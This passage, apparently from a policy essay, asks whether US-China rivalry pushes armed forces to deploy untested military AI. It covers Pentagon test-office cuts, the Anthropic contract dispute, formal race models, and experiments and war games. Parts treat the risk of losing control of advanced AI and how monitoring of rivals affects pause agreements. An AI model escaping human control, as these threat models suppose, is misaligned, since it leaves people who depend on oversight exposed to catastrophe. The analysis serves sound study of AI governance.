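In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He justified this partly by saying that competitors were deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. He also gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and the same 120 days to update their buying procedures so that new models arrive faster. Officials were therefore supposed to be speeding up purchases while the standard tests were still being written.

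*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives separate assessments of the memo by two experts, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo requires speed and safeguards together. Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy group EPIC is harsher in its statement *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which calls the memo's language on civil liberties "lip service".

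### Control in Chinese military writing

Chinese specialists also write about wanting control over military AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust AI systems. In a December 2021 position paper, the Chinese government called for weapons to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time.

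This writing is limited evidence, because a position paper is diplomacy and journal authors may not decide what the army fields. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* also notes that some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. Chinese officers could therefore want control and still expect to lose it. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army, which gives it a reason to distrust weapons that act alone, but it might distrust its officers even more, as Horowitz argues about autocracies.

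### A competition to adopt

Scharre told Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, with AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He thinks the most important thing in a military revolution is working out how best to use a technology, more than getting it first or having the best version. If he is right, a crew that spends a year of trials learning what a system can and can't do may end up ahead of a rival crew that received the same system earlier.

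Scharre also finds "healthy scepticism" about AI among senior American officers, most of whom want a person in the loop even though official policy does not require one. He compares them to cavalry officers who were unenthusiastic about tanks. The comparison also suggests that their scepticism may not prevail, because the cavalry lost that argument. Scharre expects the outcome to depend on what works on the battlefield, which could push people out of many decisions over the coming decades.

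The 1% figure is a poor measure of how much pressure officials feel. Software costs much less than warships, and a ministry could reduce its AI spending in the short term by dropping all its safety trials for AI.

### Failures that ordinary use doesn't reveal

A commander who sincerely wants a weapon to work may still be satisfied with an unsafe one, because its worst failures may be very rare. Suppose each use of a system carries an independent chance *p* of catastrophic failure. The chance of *n* uses without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 uses with no catastrophe, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Few armed forces could stage that many realistic air battles. A system that got through 300 trials without a catastrophe could still fail catastrophically in nearly one use in 100.

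That calculation assumes that the trials resemble actual conditions, and for some uses they can't. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and treated the report as a false alarm. Scharre asks what an AI system would have done in his place. Nobody has data on surprise nuclear attacks, so engineers have nothing to train such a system on and no good way to test its judgement.

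Armies also want control mainly to prevent failures that would hurt them. No commander would accept a weapon that mistook one in ten of its own soldiers for the enemy. If Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli army did accept a list of Palestinians with that error rate. The objection is therefore stronger for weapons that can backfire on their owners than for those that mainly harm other people.

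### The cuts to the testing office

Armed forces that want control over their AI systems still have to pay for it, and they sometimes decide not to. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. That autumn, Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported that officials had told congressional auditors that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

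The largest cuts fell on the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether new weapons of all kinds work before troops get them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian posts, from an authorised 126 (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He also ended its contractor support within seven days.

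*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined the effects. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had to oversee more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and the end of one contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. The office also lost the directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

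These numbers somewhat overstate the loss. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The auditors also found an increased risk of hidden faults, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But outsiders may struggle to find such a case. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) and other members of Congress complained in an August letter that all the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

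Hegseth's memo does not mention China or any other rival. The reasons he gave were redundancy, bureaucracy, faster deployment and savings of more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Operational risk is the danger to troops in battle, so he presumably had some opponent in mind, but the reasons he gave in the memo are mostly domestic.

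The history of the Pentagon's operational testing office suggests that rivalry does not automatically weaken testing. Congress created the office in 1983, a tense year in the Cold War and the year of Petrov's false alarm, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5. The reasons were partly domestic, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures. But having a dangerous rival may even have made Congress less willing to tolerate unreliable weapons.

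Congress could strengthen the rules again. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would put the directive's review process into law, require that operators be able to intervene in or shut down autonomous systems, and create a register of failures and near misses. But Liang says the bill's path through the full Congress is uncertain, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds. Until such a bill passes, a defence secretary can rewrite the main American safeguards on autonomous weapons, because they are policies.

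### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces may also mean something different by "control" than safety researchers do. Anthropic had agreed to supply its Claude models to the Pentagon but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared its models a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days.

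A federal judge in California ruled over the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, but in September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different legal rule, upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop the model from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

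One version of the argument that armed forces want control is that commanders do not want a supplier to be able to switch off a system in the middle of a mission. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to prevent this. But this kind of control does not make the model more predictable. It also removes a limit that an outside party had placed on autonomous weapons, one of the uses where unpredictability matters most.

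Rivalry only partly explains the dispute. A government whose main concern was staying ahead of China would have a strong reason to keep one of the leading American models, and Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing Anthropic's talent and technology. Hegseth could answer that a restricted model is little use in a war. Either way, the dispute was largely about who decides what the military may do with AI, and that question would remain even if China stopped competing.

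Competition between companies also mattered. Nguyen notes that the Pentagon turned to other vendors after Anthropic refused. A company that insists on a safeguard can lose the contract to one that does not, which gives suppliers a reason to drop safeguards. A treaty between states would not necessarily change that.

If armed forces reliably insisted on control, the end of a rivalry would change little, because they would already be holding back the systems they could not trust. The cuts and the dispute make it hard to believe that US forces do so in 2026, but they don't show that peace with China would repair the damage. If competition with China eased and the testing office still had only 30 civilian posts, its weakness would look like a domestic choice. If Congress restored the office's staff while the competition continued, that would be good evidence that a state can test its weapons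 properly during a rivalry.

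## What formal models predict when competition falls

In a formal model, the strength of the rivalry between states is a number, so a modeller can lower it and see whether the model predicts that their armed forces would test AI more thoroughly. Nobody can run that experiment on the real rivalry between the United States and China. The modeller specifies who is competing, what each side can choose and what each outcome is worth to it, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no side would gain by changing its own choice alone.

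The numbers in these models are illustrative, so a disaster risk of 50% is not a forecast. Most of the models describe a race to build one very powerful system, which the winner then uses, so they fit superintelligence better than drones or targeting software. The models are useful because their assumptions are explicit, so anyone can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Enmity and the number of rivals

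Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

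A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, is how much worse a team rates a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each win it takes from a rival gains it *se*. But its AI has also become more dangerous by *ε*, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

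*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, this formula gives 1 or more, and the teams simply take full precautions.

With *µ* = 1, two teams with maximum enmity choose *s* = 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Halving their enmity removes the risk. Five teams with maximum enmity run an 80% risk, and halving their enmity only reduces it to 60%. Each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI. Their enmity would have to fall to 0.2 before they took full precautions.

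The two-team result, which favours easing rivalry between two states, depends on nobody knowing who is ahead. If everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *Δ*, which is true when *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*. The leader sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, or chooses full safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

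For two teams and *µ* = 1, averaging over all possible leads gives a disaster risk of *e* − *e*²/3, which is about 67% at *e* = 1 and 42% at *e* = 0.5. Halving enmity lowers the risk much less than before because the size of the lead now matters too. A leader ahead by 0.01 has a safety level of 0.01 if enmity is 1 and 0.02 if enmity is 0.5, so it takes almost no precautions either way. With enmity at 0.5, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions in only a quarter of races.

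The table gives the risk of disaster at *µ* = 1 for each of the three cases that Armstrong and colleagues analysed.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, by 11 to 50 percentage points. Risk also falls as *µ* rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Even two completely hostile teams that know nothing about each other take full precautions when *µ* = 2.

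In this model, the only drawback of safety precautions is that they slow a team down. A team without rivals gains nothing from speed, so it always takes full precautions. The model therefore can't be used to test whether unsafe deployment falls when rivalry ends, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that it does. It leaves out pressures that don't depend on a rival, such as a funding deadline like the one behind the V-22 Osprey's missing tests, or a minister who wants to save money on testers.

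### Leaders and laggards

Real states often know roughly who is ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when such states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks, which is very close to the question about military AI. They find that it depends on how hostile the states are to each other and how far ahead the leader is.

If hostility between the two states is moderate, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so the shared risk is lower while one state is clearly behind. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage. Catching up then makes the world safer, because the laggard can compete without gambling.

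Less hostility should therefore help by removing the trailing state's reason to gamble. But if a rival is hostile, capable and only slightly behind, trying to stay safe by keeping it behind, for example with controls on chip exports, may be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calculates what happens when one competitor gets cheaper computing power than the others. A big enough discount can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because the favoured competitor gets so far ahead that the others practically cannot compete, and it can spend its resources on safety. But a small discount can increase the risk if safety gets harder as systems become more powerful.

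The leader could also offer the laggard benefits for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside authority to enforce it, but only under some conditions. One condition Jensen and colleagues describe is that the leader and the laggard must not be too close in capability.

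### When safer technology invites more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns of risk compensation, taking more risk because a technology has become safer. In an invented example, a state can field a cautious version of a drone swarm or a more powerful one. The cautious version is worth 10 units and has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in which the state would lose 100. The powerful version is worth 20 units but has a 30% chance of causing the same disaster. Subtracting the expected loss leaves 8 units for the cautious version and −10 for the powerful one, so the state chooses the cautious version.

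Engineers then reduce the powerful version's risk from 30% to 10%. That version is now worth 10 units, so the state switches to it, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. The engineers' work would lower the risk of disaster only if it brought the powerful version's risk below 2%.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe expect this effect when competitors are not already deploying their riskiest technologies. If a state is already using its most dangerous technology, making that technology safer can't lead the state to use a more dangerous one. The effect is therefore more likely after a rivalry has eased and states have set their riskiest systems aside. A partial improvement in safety could then lead states to use those systems again, even though relations between them haven't worsened.

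### What each side knows about the other

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part. Two states race to build a military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where exp is the exponential function, the lead is the difference between the two states' performance, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. Cutting corners for a small lead is hardly worth it when *m* is 1 but very tempting when *m* is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues accordingly found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

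Emery-Xu and colleagues also compared states that know only their own capability with states that know each other's. If openness reveals that the two are far apart, they compete less. Albert Einstein, for example, later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But if openness reveals that the two are nearly equal, they cut safety drastically to win. The researchers found that the calming effect is stronger except in highly decisive races.

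A small lead in most military AI probably isn't decisive. If Scharre is right that the United States and China are competing to adopt AI well rather than to get it first, each would probably be safer if it knew more about what the other could do. It is much less clear that this knowledge would make them safer when competing for superintelligence, where many who favour racing expect the winner to take everything.

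### Racing or pacing together

All this concerns knowing a rival's capability, not knowing whether the rival is keeping a promise to slow down. The second problem became more topical in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether competitors would slow down without a government forcing them. They modelled two firms but suggested in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

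Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur at any time, with hazard rate *λ*. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

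The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard is constant and the firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge. If both race forever, each firm's profits are worth

1 / (*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*),

measured against its starting profit. If both keep pace with safety, they are worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

Racing firms grow faster but face the hazard *λ*. If *r* = 0.15, *α* − *β* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 10 and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + *λ*), so the two are equal when *λ* = 0.05. Both firms do better by racing if *λ* is lower and by pacing if it is higher.

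This comparison shows which joint outcome the firms would prefer, but they may not reach it. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing can be an equilibrium once the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the same 0.05. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.10 if *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.1.

| Hazard *λ* | Equilibria | Effect of a promise to slow down |
|---|---|---|
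| Below 0.05 | Racing only | Each firm gains by breaking it |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing and pacing | It can hold if each expects the other to keep it |
| Above 0.10 | Pacing only | The firms can hold back without it |

At a hazard of 0.08, racing is worth about 7.7 to each firm and pacing is worth 10, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. This is much like Jervis's Stag Hunt, and an agreement could be very useful because it only has to change what each firm expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.03, the firms don't want to slow down. Their profits don't include the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so the choice that is best for them may be terrible for the public.

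Fudenberg and Koh don't calculate the effect of weaker rivalry, but it follows from their formulas. If half of what a firm gains from its own progress comes from pulling ahead of its rival and half from the technology itself, removing the rivalry would lower *α* from 0.2 to 0.1 and *β* from 0.1 to almost nothing. The difference between them would still be 0.1, so the lower limit would stay at 0.05, but the upper limit would fall from 0.10 to about 0.05. Firms facing a hazard of 0.08 would no longer risk getting stuck in a race that neither wanted, but firms facing a hazard of 0.03 would race as before, because the gain from the technology alone would be enough to justify the hazard.

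Easing rivalry can also lead firms to race in this model. Suppose a rival's progress becomes less harmful to a firm, so that *β* falls from 0.1 to 0.06, but the firm gains as much as before from its own progress. The lower limit then rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and firms that were pacing at a hazard of 0.06 start to race, because racing together has become more profitable. Lower enmity never has this effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The effect of better relations seems to depend on whether they reduce the gain from getting ahead or only the harm from falling behind.

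### How quickly a rival's conduct becomes visible

A firm can break a promise in secret if its rival sees only the systems it has deployed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between developing a system and deploying it. A firm that cheats builds a lead during the lag, and keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

With the values used above (*α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.1), secretly racing is worth

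1/*λ* − exp(−*λL*) × [1/*λ* − 1/(*λ* + 0.05)],

compared with 10 for pacing. If the rates are per year and the hazard is 0.06, pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than about two years. At 0.08 the lag can be about eight years, and above 0.10 pacing holds however long the lag is. The years themselves mean little, because the rates are made up. But the pattern is useful, since it suggests that states need the best monitoring when they think the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow a company's internal work, so that rivals don't have to wait for a release.

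Delay in learning that a rival has stopped does more damage in Fudenberg and Koh's other model. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, and that the danger comes from developing more advanced AI rather than from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, both stop at some point. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped first would fall behind, and the danger would continue because its rival, not yet knowing, would keep developing.

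Faster detection removes that equilibrium, but then each firm would like to stop second, once it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Transparency can therefore help or hurt if the firms are also unsure whether their rival is rational. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race forever, and somewhat faster detection can rule out stopping immediately because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to go first. Much faster detection makes stopping immediately possible again. So an inspection system between two states that half trust each other might have to be very quick to do any good.

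### How much of the haste comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much each cause of racing contributes. The competitors are three AI companies rather than states, and they are in a "takeoff" period that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research.

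The companies have three reasons to hurry. They value a payoff more if it comes sooner. Each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Arriving early also improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and Gan calls this last effect the contest. A company in the race accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the company's cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that served all three companies, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

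| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full race | 50% | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Prize for speed, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, and the common rule extends it to 69 months. Together, the contest and the uncounted hazard raise the risk from 6% to 75%, an increase of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that increase depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the increase. If the companies already count all their hazard, removing the contest cuts the risk only from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the increase. The two shares average 65%.

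The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. The starting level of danger also matters. If a full race carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, competition for the prize would account for 69% or 20% of the extra risk, depending on the order, with an average of 44%. Within a single model, then, its share ranges from a fifth to nine-tenths.

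These shares are also weaker evidence than they look. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the speed the scenario assumes. The two weaker reasons for hurrying could not produce that speed, so the contest had to make up the difference. If real companies hurry because of overconfidence or a funding deadline, this method would wrongly attribute their haste to competition.

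In the same model, if only one company slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their spending on capability only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Risk compensation weakens the benefit of safety work in this model but doesn't reverse it. Making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but the companies speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%.

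If every company published its discoveries about capability immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and incompletely, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. States are even less likely to publish their weapon designs.

### Can self-interest support a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two states might stop developing superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. In its model, each state either races, with a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses and removes that risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1 because a catastrophe may be far worse than victory is good.

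Roussel and colleagues illustrate two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, consider a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) between two equally capable states, where *C* is how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe win is. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This falls below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6, which makes a mutual pause stable. A state will pause even while its rival races only if *C* reaches about 8.9. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

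If the rivalry eases and *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If both governments think *C* is 1.2, they are certain to race when *W* is 1 but could sustain a pause when *W* is 0.7. They could still race at 0.7, so diplomats would have to secure the pause.

A lead makes the outcome worse for some values of *C*. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of races in which both make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the two states were equal, they could agree to stop at *C* = 2.

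Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see losing control as costly. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This shows that concern has grown, but the model requires governments to think that losing control is worse than winning is good, by a large enough margin. Hegseth's January memo, which put speed ahead of alignment, suggests that at least one important government was far short of that margin. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a moratorium could fail for practical reasons, such as a lack of ways to verify it, even if both states wanted one.

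### The assumptions behind the answers

The models' predictions depend heavily on what a developer would do without a rival. Armstrong and colleagues assume it would be perfectly careful, but *Racing to Ruin* allows it to take risks for the sake of the technology. In one of its examples, each further step in technology raises a firm's profits by 0.3 through a larger prize and by another 0.5 through a larger share of that prize. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows, and both firms can go on until it reaches 0.8, the sum of the two gains. By then, the chance that a disaster has happened is about 78%. If the shares were fixed, so that neither firm could gain from the other, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, and the chance would be 22%. Ending the competition removes most of the risk in this example, but the remaining risk would still be very high for a government to accept.

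The models also assume that a disaster hurts every competitor. That is reasonable for superintelligence, but not for weapons whose failures mostly harm people abroad. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms limit their pace only because a disaster would end their own profits. If the harm fell on others, they would race as if the hazard were close to zero. The hopeful results about self-interest therefore don't apply to AI that mainly endangers foreigners or civilians in a war zone.

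Models that treat each state as a single player with one set of interests leave out most of the domestic causes of haste. Roussel and colleagues recognise this and mention that an American government also has to think about the next election. Lowering *e* in such a model changes the behaviour of everyone in the state at once, which is probably the model's least realistic feature.

Finally, players act on the danger they perceive, and officials may misjudge it. Suppose the true hazard in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is 0.08 but both governments believe it is 0.03. They will race whether or not they are rivals, because they expect to benefit from the technology itself. Better relations would not stop them from racing until somebody convinced them of the danger. If they already believed the true figure, both would prefer to pace, and an agreement might be enough to bring that about.

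## Experiments and simulated races with human players

Researchers have put people into artificial races to see what they do, because formal models assume that players work out their best move and make it, whereas real people copy each other, misread the rules and lose their nerve. Other researchers have asked members of the public, and in one case senior military officers, whether a rival's weapons would change their view of AI in war.

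### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report the closest thing to a laboratory test of an AI race. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company racing a competitor to "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

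Playing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But at the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair played under only one of these maximums.

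These rules imply the following expected earnings for one player, in points, over nine rounds, the average length of such a race.

| How the pair plays | Maximum 10% | Maximum 60% | Maximum 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| This player is Unsafe once, the other always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe do much worse than two who always choose Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe opponent wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even at the highest maximum. So the main temptation is to finish half a step ahead.

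Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both cases. At that rate, a winner in the 90% group had roughly an even chance of losing everything. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict who would play Unsafe, but it didn't.

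They added the 10% maximum later, and the Unsafe rate in that group was 64%. The groups played on different dates and contained different people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe rates may therefore not be a response to lower risk, although it looks like one. It was significant in a simple comparison, but not in the main regressions, which adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

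### Copying the opponent

The findings that support the rivalry argument come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance. It covers 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient is about 0.6, which means the odds nearly doubled. A player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing Unsafe would have about a 65% chance.

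This resembles a race to the bottom, but the effect is less certain in Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general leaning towards Unsafe. In that model, the coefficient falls to 0.28, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players favoured Unsafe from the start. The researchers warn against reading these associations as the effect of one move on the next.

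The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the full regression and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to models in which a player who is close behind takes risks to catch up.

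### The missing control group

Every pair in the experiment raced for the same prize under the same competitive rules, and only the maximum risk changed. Fernández Domingos and Han list this as a limitation, but still recommend that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their results can't show what that would achieve, because nobody played without a rival.

A control group could have filled this gap if each player in it received 50 points at the end whatever the other player did, plus 1 point for every Safe round and 2 for every Unsafe one, with the same risk of a setback. When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, playing Unsafe would lose money on average, so anyone who still chose it would have some reason other than competition. A fall in the Unsafe rate from 56% to 10% would suggest that rivalry explained most of the risky play, while a fall to only 45% would suggest that most of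 it would have happened without competition. When the maximum risk was 10%, always playing Unsafe would earn about 61 points and always playing Safe 59, so even a player without a rival would have a small reason to take the risk.

Other economists have run tournament experiments that vary the competition itself. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in these experiments often take greater risks when the contest is closer to winner-takes-all or when they have little chance of winning. These studies are better evidence that competition causes risk-taking, but they rarely involve repeated rounds in which the risky choice also speeds up a technology's development.

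The setback also took earnings only from the winner, so a reckless opponent could harm a player only by winning the race. If both players suffered the disaster, as in the formal models, a player might hold back for fear of causing it, or give up on caution because the other player could cause it anyway. And a player who risks a £2 prize is in a very different position from a defence minister who fears losing a war.

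### Intelligence Rising

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, all trying to build "radically transformative AI", AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

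A game usually had eight to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least ten games, most players already worked in AI development or governance. Each turn, a team chose two policy actions and divided up its research effort, and it could keep either secret. When a team deployed its most advanced AI, a dice roll partly determined whether the system was safe.

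Cooperation was difficult, and the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a large research capacity cheated, and cyberattacks or military conflict often followed in the closing minutes. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

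No team delayed the final deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many of the players worried about AI safety in real life. But the decision often came on the last turn, so a team that waited might have no later turn in which to benefit, whereas real governments expect to be around the following year. Teams that paused earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, often had better outcomes.

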